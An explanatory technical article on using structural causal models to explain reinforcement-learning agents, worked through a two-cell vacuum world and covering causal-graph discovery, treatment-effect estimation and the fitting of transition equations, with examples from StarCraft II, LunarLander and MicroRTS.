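# Structural causal models as explanations of reinforcement-learning agents: learning the environment's dynamics and rewards

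## The environment, the policy and the structural causal model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. What it learns is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, and nobody can tell from those weights why the agent did one thing and not another. Researchers can instead explain the environment the agent acts in, including what an action changes, what those changes lead to, and how they affect the reward. To do this, they fit a structural causal model, which is a formal description of these chains of effects, to the environment and derive explanations from it.

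### States, actions and rewards

The usual description of an agent's world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of

- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward function R, which gives a number for each step;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes a reward worth less the later it comes.

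The Markov assumption, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) states it, is that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The agent is trained to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The transition probabilities make up the environment's transition dynamics, and the way states and actions produce the reward is its reward process. Neither the dynamics nor the reward process includes the policy.

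*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) illustrates its method with the vacuum world, a toy example from an AI textbook. A robot vacuum operates in two adjacent cells. Three variables describe the state: the robot's position (1 or 2), whether cell 1 is clean, and whether cell 2 is clean. The actions are Left, Right and Suck. A move into the outer wall fails, and an extra outcome variable, "blocked", records this. The paper gives no numbers for this example, so suppose that the suction motor works nine times out of ten, that turning a dirty cell clean earns 10 points, and that bumping into the wall loses 1.

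Suppose the vacuum is in cell 1, which is clean, while cell 2 is dirty. Its policy is to choose Suck if its cell is dirty and otherwise to cross to the other cell. With γ = 0.9, its expected return V once it is in cell 2 satisfies V = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × γ × V, because a failed attempt leaves it in the same spot one step later. That gives V ≈ 9.9. Crossing takes one step, so the expected return for going Right from cell 1 is discounted to about 8.9. Choosing Suck first, to no effect, would lower the return to about 8.0, and first moving Left into the wall would lower it to about 7.0. Right is therefore the best action, but these values don't show that it is useful because it gets the vacuum to the dirt.

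A state made of named variables is called a factored state. Three two-valued variables give 8 states. With three actions, there are 24 state-action pairs, each with its own probabilities over 8 next states, so the full table has 192 numbers. Separating the variables shows that nearly all of the table is repetition, because where the vacuum goes next does not depend on dirt, and what happens to cell 1 does not depend on whether cell 2 is clean.

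### The same world as equations

A structural causal model (SCM) keeps those regularities and drops the table. In the definition that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, take over from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, an SCM has four parts, ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. V holds the endogenous variables, the ones inside the model. U holds the exogenous variables, or noise, whose values come from outside. F contains one structural equation for each variable in V,

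vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the variable's parents (the variables in V that directly affect it) and uᵢ for the noise that enters its equation. P(U) is the probability distribution of the noise. All the chance in the model sits there. Once the noise has its values, the equations determine everything else.

The direction of the arrow matters because the right-hand side of a structural equation determines the left, and not the other way round. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, compare such an equation to an assignment statement in a programming language. For example, carrying the vacuum to cell 2 changes what Suck can clean, but wiping cell 2 with a cloth does not move the vacuum.

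For the vacuum world, let a prime mark the value at the next step, let 1 stand for clean and 0 for dirty, and let U be 1 when the motor works, which happens with probability 0.9. Then:

- position′ ← 1 if the action is Left; 2 if it is Right; position if it is Suck
- clean1′ ← 1 if clean1 = 1, or if the action is Suck, position = 1 and U = 1; otherwise 0
- clean2′ ← 1 if clean2 = 1, or if the action is Suck, position = 2 and U = 1; otherwise 0
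- blocked ← 1 if the action is Left at position 1 or Right at position 2; otherwise 0
- reward ← 10 × (clean1′ − clean1 + clean2′ − clean2) − blocked

The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects. Position and action both point to position′ and to blocked. Clean1, position and action point to clean1′, and clean2, position and action point to clean2′. The reward has arrows from blocked and from the present and next values of both cleanliness variables. Excluding the reward, the graph has 10 of the 16 possible arrows from the four inputs to the four outputs. A missing arrow, such as the one from clean1 to clean2′, means that the first variable does not directly affect the second. Bareinboim and colleagues would add a two-headed arrow between clean1′ and clean2′, since the same motor noise enters both equations. The graph has no loops, even though a cell's cleanliness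 depends on its earlier cleanliness, because clean1 and clean1′ are separate variables. Halpern and Pearl point out that time stamps can always put variables in an order that avoids loops.

Vocabulary varies between papers, and the term "exogenous" can be confusing. In most other work it means the noise, but Yu and colleagues use it for the current state and action variables, which their model takes as inputs and whose causes it does not represent. Their model has no separate noise variables. Instead, each equation returns a probability distribution for a variable, given its parents.

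The action in the vacuum world still has no equation. A standard MDP leaves the action open, but a full SCM in Bareinboim and colleagues' sense includes an equation for it, which is the policy of whoever has been acting so far. For the vacuum, this would be "action ← Suck if the cell at the current position is dirty, otherwise the move to the other cell".

### One graph for each action

In the equations above, the action is one input among several. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, instead proposed the action influence model (AIM), in which each action has its own equations. They add the set of actions to the SCM and write F with the subscript X.A for the function that gives variable X when the agent takes action A. Rewards are the variables with no arrows leading out of them in the graph. Because the agent's state supplies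 a value for every state variable, they treat the exogenous variables as irrelevant and leave them out of their drawings.

Fixing the action in the vacuum's equations shows what the arrangement does. The cells of this table list what each variable still depends on.

| Variable | Left | Right | Suck |
|---|---|---|---|
| position′ | nothing (always 1) | nothing (always 2) | position |
| clean1′ | clean1 | clean1 | clean1, position, noise |
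| clean2′ | clean2 | clean2 | clean2, position, noise |
| blocked | position | position | nothing (always 0) |

Without noise and reward, the graph for Suck has five arrows and the graphs for Left and Right have three each. Left and Right have the same arrows and differ only in their equations. In the single graph, position points to clean1′ whatever the agent does. The AIM shows that position affects the dirt only under Suck, which is the useful part for somebody who wants to know what an action is good for.

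Madumal and colleagues' main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with 4 actions and 9 state variables. The number of units the agent has depends on its supply depots and barracks only when it trains new units, so the arrows from those two variables to the number of units are labelled with that action.

Yu and colleagues describe an AIM as an ensemble of SCMs, one per action, with one equation for each pair of an action and an endogenous variable. The vacuum world needs 12 equations, not counting the reward. This structure causes problems when the graph has to be learned from data. A learner would have to divide its data among the actions and find each graph from its own share, and an engine throttle with a continuous range of settings has infinitely many actions. Yu and colleagues therefore fit one SCM for all actions and then derive the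 separate graphs from it.

### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

Bareinboim and colleagues sort the questions that an SCM can answer by whether the questioner is seeing, doing or imagining. The three kinds are easy to confuse in ordinary language, where all of them are phrased as "what happens if".

An observer knows that the vacuum is in cell 1 but has not looked at the floor, and thinks each cell is as likely to be dirty as clean. If the observer sees the vacuum go Right, they can predict with certainty that cell 1 will be clean afterwards, because the policy leaves a cell only when there is nothing to pick up.

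Now suppose somebody uses a remote control to send the vacuum Right. This is an intervention, because it sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. In the model, "action ← Right" replaces the policy's equation and all the other equations stay the same. The probability that cell 1 is clean afterwards is one half, the same as before, because moving away doesn't clean the cell and a forced move gives no information about the floor.

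The two answers agree again once the observer knows the full state, because the action then reveals nothing new. But they differ in an MDP that Bareinboim and colleagues write out for a shop's inventory, where the manager's own errors affect both the order and the next day's stock. In the shop's records, an empty store with no order has a 10 per cent chance of being full the next day. If a program free of the manager's errors places no order in the same situation, the chance is 82 per cent. A table of transition probabilities can hold either set of numbers, and Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the standard MDP covers only one layer of questions at a time. An agent that chooses by the recorded state alone has no such hidden influence, so the problem mostly doesn't arise in its own data.

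A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened. In one such case, both cells are dirty, the vacuum presses Suck in cell 1, and the dirt stays. The counterfactual question is whether cell 2 would have come clean if the vacuum had been there instead. The failure shows that the motor was not working, so U = 0. With position set to 2 and U kept at 0, the equations give clean2′ = 0, so cell 2 would have stayed dirty. A new attempt in cell 2 would succeed 90 per cent of the time, but this attempt would have failed in either cell. If each cell had a separate noise term, every transition probability would stay the same, but the counterfactual chance of success would also be 90 per cent. This is why counterfactuals are harder to infer from data than interventions.

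### From causal explanation to learned graphs

Structural equations are much older than reinforcement learning. Halpern and Pearl trace them to Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and use Pearl's later version to define when one event is the actual cause of another. In the second part of the same work, they use this definition to define explanation. An explanation is, roughly, a fact that the asker does not know for certain and that would, if true, be a cause of what is being explained. What counts as an explanation therefore depends on what the asker already knows. In an example they take from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, a man who worked for years in asbestos manufacturing develops lung cancer. His job explains the illness to someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer but not where he worked, while someone who already knows about his job needs to be told about the link between asbestos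 and cancer.

Madumal and colleagues adapted this account to reinforcement-learning agents in 2020. They added actions and, unlike the original account, assume no knowledge of what the person asking for an explanation already knows. They draw the graph by hand and fit the equations by regression while the agent is still training. They require the equations only to be "good enough" for explaining, and they name the hand-drawn graph as a weakness of the method. Yu and colleagues addressed this weakness in 2023 by using statistical tests to find the arrows from recorded transitions, though a person still has to supply the variables.

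### Fidelity to the environment and fidelity to the policy

Fidelity to the environment is how closely the fitted model matches the true dynamics and rewards. A model with perfect fidelity to the environment can still give the wrong reason for an agent's action. Suppose the vacuum goes Right from a clean cell 1. According to the environment's equations, Right changes the position, the new position lets Suck clean cell 2, and a newly clean cell earns 10 points. This causal chain is correct, but the policy in this example does not use clean2 when the vacuum is in cell 1, so the vacuum would have gone Right even if cell 2 had already been clean. The environment's equations do not include the policy, so they cannot establish an explanation's fidelity to the policy, which is how closely it matches what determines the agent's choices.

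The literature often conflates the two. Puiutta and Veith class Madumal and colleagues' model as post-hoc and local, meaning a second, simpler model that explains single decisions of the original one. Yet its equations describe the environment, not the agent's network. Madumal and colleagues do want to explain behaviour, and they test their model by task prediction, or predicting the agent's next action. The same group's follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds decision trees to represent the policy, which suggests that the environment model alone was not enough. Yu and colleagues instead train the agent on the same model that later explains it, which they argue makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. This links the model and the policy more closely, since errors in the model then affect the policy too, but the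 two can still differ. An agent trained on a perfect model of the vacuum world could still learn the rule above, which is optimal there and takes no account of the other cell.

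## Choosing the variables and finding the causal graph

Before fitting structural equations, someone has to choose the model's variables and decide which ones affect which others. This step is easy to miss in the vacuum world because the example supplies the variables. In a full-sized game or simulator, a person nearly always chooses the variables, and then either a person or an algorithm chooses the arrows between them.

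### Variables that people choose

Yu and colleagues test their method on Build-Marine, a StarCraft II task in which the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as it can. The game's interface supplies hundreds of variables, too many for their method of finding the graph's arrows, so they keep six: the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the available money, and the game time. They also reduce the action to choosing what to build next, and use simple rules for details such as where to put a new barracks. Madumal and colleagues use a similar set of nine variables for their StarCraft II agent, including the enemy units and buildings it has destroyed.

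Some environments need less pruning. In LunarLander, a standard simulated task in which the agent lands a spacecraft, Yu and colleagues use seven state variables: two for position, two for velocity, the angle, the speed of rotation, and whether the legs touch the ground. They add three outcome variables for fuel cost, crashing, and coming to rest.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses MicroRTS, a small strategy game built for research. Each frame is a 16 × 16 grid with 27 features per cell, or 6,912 numbers. Experts reduced these to counts of each type of unit on each side, such as friendly workers or enemy barracks. The paper also sets out a procedure for choosing variables. Experts first watch replays and propose variables separately, then discuss conflicting proposals while looking at the same clip, and then vote. A variable is kept if the replay data contain it, several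 experts understand it in the same way, it plausibly matters to behaviour or results, and no simpler variable already covers it. Finally, the researchers check their extraction rules against the experts' labels on clips that were not used in the discussion.

The choice of variables limits the explanations, since they can only cite variables in the model. Omitting a variable can also produce false arrows. Suppose an analyst of the vacuum world forgets to record position, and looks at the steps on which cell 1 was dirty and the vacuum chose Suck. If cell 2 was clean, the vacuum must have been in cell 1, because its policy is to suck only when its own cell is dirty, so cell 1 came clean 90 per cent of the time. If cell 2 was also dirty, the vacuum could have been in either cell. If it was in each equally often, cell 1 came clean only 45 per cent of the time. The analyst would conclude that dirt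 in one cell makes the other harder to clean. The missing position is a hidden common cause of the vacuum's choice of action and the result of that action.

### Variables learned from raw observations

Yu and colleagues consider it a weakness that their method needs variables defined in advance, and several lines of research try to remove this requirement. *CauseOccam*, Sergei Volodin's 2021 doctoral thesis, learns hidden variables from high-dimensional observations, together with a sparse causal graph over them. Yu and colleagues write that it improves understanding of the environment but gives no insight into the agent's behaviour.

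*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) also describes a theoretical obstacle to learning the variables from data. Two models with different internal variables can predict exactly the same observations, and then more data of the same kind cannot be used to tell them apart. In one result the paper draws on, a method can recover the true variables v only as ṽ = Hv + c, where the matrix H may mix the variables and c shifts them. Under stronger assumptions about the variables' distribution, the mixing goes away, and only the variables' order and each one's scale and zero point remain undetermined.

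For prediction this freedom is mostly harmless, but for explanation it isn't. Suppose a method applied to the vacuum world learned m₁ = position + clean1 and m₂ = position − clean1. These two numbers carry the same information as the originals. But under the action Right, the new position depends on nothing and clean1′ depends only on clean1, whereas

- m₁′ = 2 + (m₁ − m₂)/2
- m₂′ = 2 − (m₁ − m₂)/2

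so each new variable depends on both old ones. The missing arrows that made the graph useful have gone, and neither variable has a name in English. Even in the better case, where only order and scale are open, somebody still has to look at each learned variable and work out what to call it.

Recent systems learn objects more readily than named variables. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) starts from an encoder that turns each video frame into a fixed number of vectors, called slots, one for each object. Training hides the recent history of some objects, so the model must infer what they did from the behaviour of the others. On a benchmark of synthetic videos of interacting objects, hiding four objects raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.7 to 68.8 per cent. In a simulated manipulation task, the model performed about as well as one built on image patches while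 using about 1 per cent of the input features. Slots therefore work for prediction and control, but they fall short as material for an explanation because each slot combines everything about an object in one vector and the model has no fixed graph. Nam and colleagues use "causal" to mean predictive dependencies that stay stable when objects are hidden, and they do not claim to have identified the true causes.

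Zhang and colleagues considered methods that discover human-level concepts automatically but decided against them, because people still have to group, prune and align the results. That seems true of the field in 2026. In every explanation method whose graph this section describes, a person supplies the variables.

### Graphs drawn by hand

The vacuum world's 16 possible arrows allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different graphs. Build-Marine, with seven inputs and six outputs, has 42 possible arrows. Somebody who knows the game can fill in most of them quickly. Madumal and colleagues defend drawing the graph by hand because they consider the direction of a causal relationship much easier to specify than its equation, and because the graph can be tested against data. By leaving out an arrow, the expert predicts that one variable makes no difference to another once the rest are fixed, and recorded transitions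 can refute that prediction.

A mistake in the graph can make predictions worse. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, used causal graphs to control which inputs a neural network could use for each prediction, then deliberately corrupted the graphs. Prediction error rose in all six groups of environments, by a median factor of between 1.16 and 17.9, and Ghosh concludes that a corrupted graph is worse than no graph. These graphs came from an algorithm, but an expert who left out an arrow would also deprive the network of an input it needs.

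### One test for each possible arrow

Yu and colleagues replace the expert with a statistical rule. Write u for all the inputs (the current state variables and the action), u₋ᵢ for all of them except uᵢ, and vⱼ for one output. The rule draws an arrow from uᵢ to vⱼ exactly when

P(vⱼ | u) ≠ P(vⱼ | u₋ᵢ),

that is, when uᵢ still helps to predict vⱼ after every other input is known. Statisticians call a check of this kind a conditional-independence test.

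Holding the other inputs fixed separates causes from correlations. In the vacuum's records, clean2 predicts position′ quite well, because dirt in cell 2 keeps the vacuum there. But the dirt affects the position only through the action. If the analyst compares only records with the same action and the same current position, the correlation disappears, and the analyst correctly draws no arrow from clean2 to position′. Yu and colleagues point out that such correlations arise even when the agent acts at random, because the current state variables share a history.

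They prove that the rule finds the true parents under certain assumptions. Inputs come one step before outputs, so the direction of every arrow is known without testing. The outputs must also be independent of one another given the inputs, which rules out arrows among the next-state variables. Every indirect path from uᵢ to vⱼ then passes through another input, so conditioning on the other inputs blocks it, and any remaining dependence must come from a direct arrow.

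The vacuum world satisfies the independence assumption even though the same motor cleans both cells, because in any given state the motor can change only one of them. The assumption would fail if a single command moved the vacuum Right and then sucked, and the wheels sometimes slipped. Cell 2 would become clean only if the vacuum reached it, so clean2′ would depend on position′ within the same step. A model that draws the two values separately would sometimes predict that cell 2 was cleaned although the vacuum never left cell 1.

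The proof also assumes faithfulness, meaning that an independence in the data reflects a missing arrow and not a numerical coincidence. It further assumes that the recorded inputs include every common cause, which was not true when the analyst forgot position. This last assumption easily fails in environments with several agents, because each agent's intentions influence what happens and nobody records them. Ghosh handles this with PCMCI+, an algorithm for time series, and keeps only the arrows from one time step to a later one, assuming that hidden intentions affect the next state only through the agents' actions.

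With finite data, the rule also needs a threshold, which Yu and colleagues call η, for how much evidence of dependence is enough. A smaller η keeps fewer arrows. They set η to 0.05 to explain an already trained LunarLander policy with continuous throttles, but to 0.4 to train an agent on the same task, so the graph of an environment depends partly on what the researcher wants it for. The task has nine inputs and ten outputs, so 90 arrows are possible. If η works like an ordinary significance level, a setting of 0.05 wrongly keeps about one in twenty of the arrows that don't exist, and 0.4 keeps about two in five.

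### Masks and conditional mutual information

A yes-or-no test discards the size of a dependence. The usual measure of that size is conditional mutual information:

I(uᵢ; vⱼ | u₋ᵢ) = E[log P(vⱼ | u) − log P(vⱼ | u₋ᵢ)].

This is the average improvement in predicting vⱼ that comes from adding uᵢ to the other inputs. It is zero exactly when Yu's rule gives no arrow. A neural network can estimate both terms by predicting vⱼ once with uᵢ and once with uᵢ masked out. The researcher keeps the arrows whose value exceeds a cut-off. Wang, Xiao and colleagues took this approach in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022), and Yu and colleagues describe it as similar to their own.

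In the vacuum world, if every combination of state and action is equally frequent, position gives about 0.13 bits of information about clean1′. All of it comes from the one-sixth of records where cell 1 is dirty and the action is Suck, because position makes no difference in the others. If only one record in a hundred had that combination, the value would fall below 0.01 bits, although position would matter just as much in those records. A cut-off on this average can therefore remove the arrow for an effect that is strong but rare.

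Later work varies the setting and the form of the mask. *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) extends causal dynamics models to environments made of objects. Ghosh uses a soft mask, which weights each input by the significance of its discovered links. SPARTAN, a 2025 system that Nam and colleagues discuss, learns a network with sparse attention, so that each object's prediction depends on only a few other objects. These methods assume that there are few true dependencies, and *Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) challenges the common versions of that assumption for robotics benchmarks.

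Attention weights can suggest false causal arrows, though they are convenient because a network produces them anyway. Yu and colleagues tried them on Build-Marine by giving their network every input and reading the arrows off its attention weights. For the action of building supply depots, game time received a weight of about 0.78 as an influence on the number of depots. The agent always builds more depots as the game goes on, so time predicts their number without causing it. When Yu and colleagues ran the independence tests first, time had an arrow only to its own next value.

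### Treatment effects from regression trees

Zhang and colleagues estimate effects instead of testing for independence. Their approach comes from the statistics of medical trials, where the question is how a patient's outcome would differ with and without a treatment. Each variable in turn plays the treatment, and the change in another variable plays the outcome. The procedure has four steps:

1. Replay the trained agent's episodes, record the variables whenever any of them changes, and rescale the numerical ones to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
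2. For each ordered pair, fit a model that predicts the change in the outcome variable from the treatment variable and the remaining variables.
3. Use the model to predict the change with the treatment variable set to 1 and then to 0, and subtract. For a rescaled variable, this compares a value one standard deviation above the average with the average.
4. Keep the arrow if the middle 95 per cent of these estimated effects lies entirely above or entirely below zero.

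The fitted model is a set of Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The interval comes from the range of plausible predictions that BART produces instead of a single number. Like Yu's rule, the method assumes that the recorded variables include all common causes. Zhang and colleagues add the time step as an extra variable so that the graph has no arrow between two things that merely tend to happen at the same stage of the game.

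One difficulty in the vacuum world is that step 2 of the algorithm, as Zhang and colleagues write it, doesn't control for the outcome variable's own current value. That value matters because a cell can only become cleaner if it is dirty now. If the two cells tend to be dirty at the same times, clean2 will partly act as a proxy for the missing clean1, and the method may wrongly draw an arrow from the second cell to the first. Yu's rule avoids this by holding clean1 fixed too.

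The other difficulty is that an effect may exist only in some situations. Position makes no difference to clean1′ in five records out of six, so most of the estimated effects are zero, the interval includes zero, and the procedure drops the arrow from position to clean1′. Zhang and colleagues describe their procedure as conservative and suggest a variant that clusters the estimates and keeps an arrow if any cluster shows a consistent effect.

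They also report how the MicroRTS graph changes with the width of the interval. Widening it from 90 to 95 per cent removes five arrows, at least two of which reflect the rules of the game (bases produce workers, and barracks produce heavy units). The standard 95 per cent setting therefore omits the arrow from the red side's barracks to its heavy units, although heavy units have no other source. Widening the interval to 99 per cent removes three more arrows, including the two that show the blue side's heavy and ranged units suppressing each other.

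Zhang and colleagues read that last pair of arrows as a trade-off in the agent's production priorities. The player chooses which units to produce, and no rule of MicroRTS makes heavy units reduce the number of ranged ones. Because their MicroRTS variables are unit counts and don't include the action, each arrow combines the game's dynamics with both players' policies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the graph a surrogate for the policy's behaviour. Yu's graph includes the action as an input and is meant to describe only the environment, so its arrows mean something different.

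### The cost of independence tests

Zhang and colleagues give speed as a main reason for abandoning independence tests. They timed their method against two standard test-based algorithms, PC and FCI, and report these averages over five runs.

| Environment | Variables | PC | FCI | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 12.6 s | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
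| PongDuel | 12 | 23.2 s | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 20.9 s | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

PC starts with a link between every two variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent given some set of their neighbours, and it may have to test a great many sets to find one. FCI works in a similar way but also allows for hidden common causes. According to Zhang and colleagues, such algorithms take on the order of nᵏ⁺² operations in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and k is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has. With 14 variables and k = 4, that would be about 7.5 million operations.

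This complaint doesn't apply to Yu's rule, although they direct it at Yu and colleagues' framework among others. Time order gives the direction of each arrow, and the rule always conditions on all the other inputs, so it needs only one test per pair, or about 200 tests for 14 variables. Yu and colleagues give the total time complexity as O(n³N log N) for N recorded transitions, which includes the work inside each test. Zhang and colleagues claim O(n²) for their own method, but this counts only the pairs and leaves out the work of fitting the trees. Yu's rule also handles each pair once, and the timing experiment does not include it.

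The measured running times don't grow explosively either. PC was slightly faster with 14 variables than with 12, and its longest run took less than half a minute. The differences in running time could matter with hundreds of variables, but Zhang and colleagues say that handling that many is an unsolved problem for their own method too.

Yu's rule has a different, statistical drawback. To test one arrow, the analyst needs records that agree, at least roughly, on every other input and differ in the one under test. Each extra variable makes such records rarer. With PC, holding only one or two variables fixed is often enough, which leaves more data for each comparison.

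### Arrows that the policy's data conceal

Both methods use records of an agent that follows its policy rather than visiting states or trying actions to help the analyst. The extreme case is a policy with no randomness. Suppose the vacuum starts many episodes from randomly chosen states and always follows its usual policy, and an analyst with unlimited records applies Yu's rule.

To test whether the action affects anything, the analyst holds position, clean1 and clean2 fixed, but those three values determine the action. For example, every record with the vacuum in cell 1 and cell 1 clean has the action Right, so there is no other action to compare it with. The same is true in every other state, so no test can detect an effect of the action. The table shows the full result.

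| Output | True parents | Parents found |
|---|---|---|
| position′ | position, action | position |
| clean1′ | clean1, position, action | clean1, position |
| clean2′ | clean2, position, action | clean2, position |
| blocked | position, action | none |

Half of the ten arrows are missing, including all four from the action. This does not harm prediction of the two cleanliness variables as long as the policy stays the same, because a vacuum on a dirty cell always sucks. But in cell 1, the action and whether the cell is dirty can each be inferred from the other, so the rule discards both as redundant when choosing the causes of Position′. The model can then no longer predict whether the vacuum will stay there or cross. A graph with no arrows out of the action also cannot explain why the agent chose it.

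This example is consistent with Yu and colleagues' theorem, which allows any policy but also assumes faithfulness. A deterministic policy violates that assumption because the independences in the table come from the policy, not from missing arrows. Kori and Russo state more generally that a prediction conditional on an action also holds for an intervention on that action only if every action has some chance of occurring in each state (positivity) and no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome.

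Adding a little randomness to the vacuum's actions corrects the causal graph. If the vacuum picks one of its three actions at random on a tenth of its steps, it will drive into the outer wall on about one step in thirty. A thousand steps will then include about 33 collisions, which is enough to learn what "blocked" depends on. Yu and colleagues likewise added noise to the trained LunarLander policy when they collected their 150,000 samples.

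Ghosh systematically varied the amount of randomness in three tasks where agents have to coordinate, such as passing each other in a narrow corridor. The recorded agents followed an expert policy with probability 1 − σ and acted at random with probability σ. As σ increased, the discovered graphs came steadily closer to the true ones in every task. However, random actions in the corridor can disrupt the cooperation that needs to appear in the model's training data, so Ghosh suggests targeted randomness instead. Random actions may also do damage outside a simulator.

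Even with noisy data, the search for arrows can miss a real effect. In Build-Marine, Yu and colleagues found no arrow from the number of workers to the next amount of money, although more workers bring in more income. They attribute this to the agent exploring too little with larger numbers of workers, which left too little evidence of the effect in its records. An explanation based on this graph cannot include higher income as a reason for building workers. The missing arrow may also have made that evidence harder to collect. The agent learned partly from rollouts, or futures simulated by the fitted model. Extra workers would have brought in no extra money in those rollouts, so the agent would have had less reason to build them. Yu and colleagues repeat the search every few rounds of training so that new behaviour can reveal new arrows, but this helps only if the behaviour changes.

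In LunarLander, they found no parents for the outcome variable "resting". They again blame the data, saying that the policy gave too few opportunities to reveal what the variable depends on. This is plausible, because a lander comes to rest at most once per landing. But they also conclude that resting is not an important consideration in the agent's policy, which doesn't follow. An outcome can drop out of the graph because the agent ignores it, because it is rare, or because the agent has learned to avoid it, and the independence tests give the same result in all three cases. In the vacuum's records, for example, "blocked" has no parents because the vacuum never hits the wall, but a policy trained on the vacuum's rewards would avoid the wall because hitting it loses a point.

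## Fitting the transition equations

A causal graph shows each variable's parents but not how their values combine. For the vacuum's Suck action, the graph has arrows from clean1 and position to clean1′, but it doesn't show that suction works nine times out of ten. That number has to come from recorded transitions. Reinforcement-learning programs often already keep these in a replay buffer, where each entry holds a state, the action, the reward and the next state. Fitting an equation to the buffer is a regression problem. The inputs are the parents' values, and the output is the variable's value one step later.

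### One regression for each variable and action

Madumal and colleagues give each variable a separate regression for every action that affects it. While the agent trains, their program draws small random batches of transitions from the buffer and uses each transition to update only the equations for the action taken. For example, when the StarCraft II agent builds a supply depot, the program updates the equation for the number of depots under that action.

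The method works with any kind of regression, and Madumal and colleagues tried linear regression, decision trees and small neural networks. The vacuum world shows how much the choice can matter. Let p be 1 when the vacuum is in cell 1 and 0 when it is in cell 2, and suppose that the four combinations of clean1 and p are equally common among the Suck records. The best linear equation is then

clean1′ = 0.225 + 0.55 × clean1 + 0.45 × p.

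| Cell 1 before | Vacuum in | True chance that cell 1 is clean afterwards | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dirty | cell 1 | 0.9 | 0.675 |
| dirty | cell 2 | 0 | 0.225 |
| clean | cell 1 | 1 | 1.225 |
| clean | cell 2 | 1 | 0.775 |

One of these "chances" is above 1, and another gives the vacuum a positive chance of cleaning a cell it isn't in. The linear equation fails because position matters only when cell 1 is dirty, and a sum of separate effects cannot express that. A decision tree can express it by splitting the records by clean1, then splitting the dirty ones by position. Its three branches end in 1, 0.9 and 0. A neural network could learn the same function, but nobody could read it from the weights.

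Madumal and colleagues conclude that linear regression is adequate in most cases and that neural networks add little. For StarCraft II, fitting took 0.14 seconds with linear regression, 0.03 seconds with decision trees and 3.3 seconds with neural networks. However, they compare the regressors by how well the fitted equations predict the agent's next action, which is weak evidence of how well the equations describe the environment. They also acknowledge that their StarCraft II study makes a strong assumption of linearity.

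A more basic problem is that, in the paper's own example, the equation for supply depots has the number of workers as its only input. Building a depot adds one to the current number of depots, but a regression on workers alone doesn't include that number. It can only predict the typical number of depots for an agent with that many workers, which reflects how the agent's games usually develop rather than what the action adds.

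### What splitting by action costs

Yu and colleagues object that fitting separate equations for each action wastes data and duplicates parameters. In the vacuum world, clean1′ equals clean1 under both Left and Right, but separate regressions must each learn this from their own share of the records. If the agent takes an action on 1 per cent of steps, only 10 of every thousand records can be used to fit all of that action's equations.

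Yu and colleagues measured a related loss of accuracy in a small artificial environment with misleading correlations. When they searched for a separate graph for each action, they classified 97.0 per cent of the possible dependencies correctly. Their own method, which starts from a single graph, reached 99.3 per cent. The comparison covers only the arrows, not the equations, but the separate searches have the same shortage of records.

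Splitting the data also rules out continuous actions, such as LunarLander's two throttles, unless an analyst groups similar settings together. Dividing each throttle's range, from −1 to 1, into ten bands would make 100 combinations. Yu and colleagues' 150,000 samples would then average 1,500 per combination, and the model's ten output variables would need 1,000 equations. Throttle settings of 0.19 and 0.21 would fall in different bands and share no data, although they have nearly the same effect. Madumal and colleagues say their model cannot handle continuous actions accurately, and they name this as the problem in BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot.

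### One network for all actions

Yu and colleagues instead fit one network for each output variable and use it for every action. The network predicts the variable from its parents in the graph, and the action controls how much each parent counts. For an output v, the calculation has six steps:

1. **Encoders.** The inputs may be single numbers or vectors of different lengths. A separate encoder for each input variable turns its value into a vector of a common length, written s̃ᵢ for state variable i.
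2. **Contributions.** A linear map turns each encoded parent into a contribution vector, cᵢ = Wₛs̃ᵢ + bₛ.
3. **Action embedding.** A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of network that reads its inputs one after another, combines the encoded action variables into one vector e. Two more linear maps produce a query vector q = W_q e + b_q and the action's own contribution c_a = W_a e + b_a.
4. **Influence weights.** Each state variable has a key vector kᵢ, which the network learns in training. The score of a variable is the product kᵢᵀq, and the scores determine the weights:
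   - αᵢ = exp(kᵢᵀq) / (1 + Σ exp(kₘᵀq)) for state variable i
   - α_a = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(kₘᵀq)) for the action

   where the sum runs over all the parents m among the state variables.
5. **Weighted sum.** The network adds up the contributions, h = Σ αᵢcᵢ + α_a c_a.
6. **Decoder.** A final network turns h into a probability distribution for v. For a real-valued variable, it gives the mean and variance of a normal distribution. For a discrete variable, it gives the probability of each value.

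All the outputs share the encoders and keys, so every transition helps train them, whatever its action. Each output has its own linear maps, GRU and decoder. Because the weighted sum and the GRU accept any number of inputs, the same network still works when a later search adds or removes arrows.

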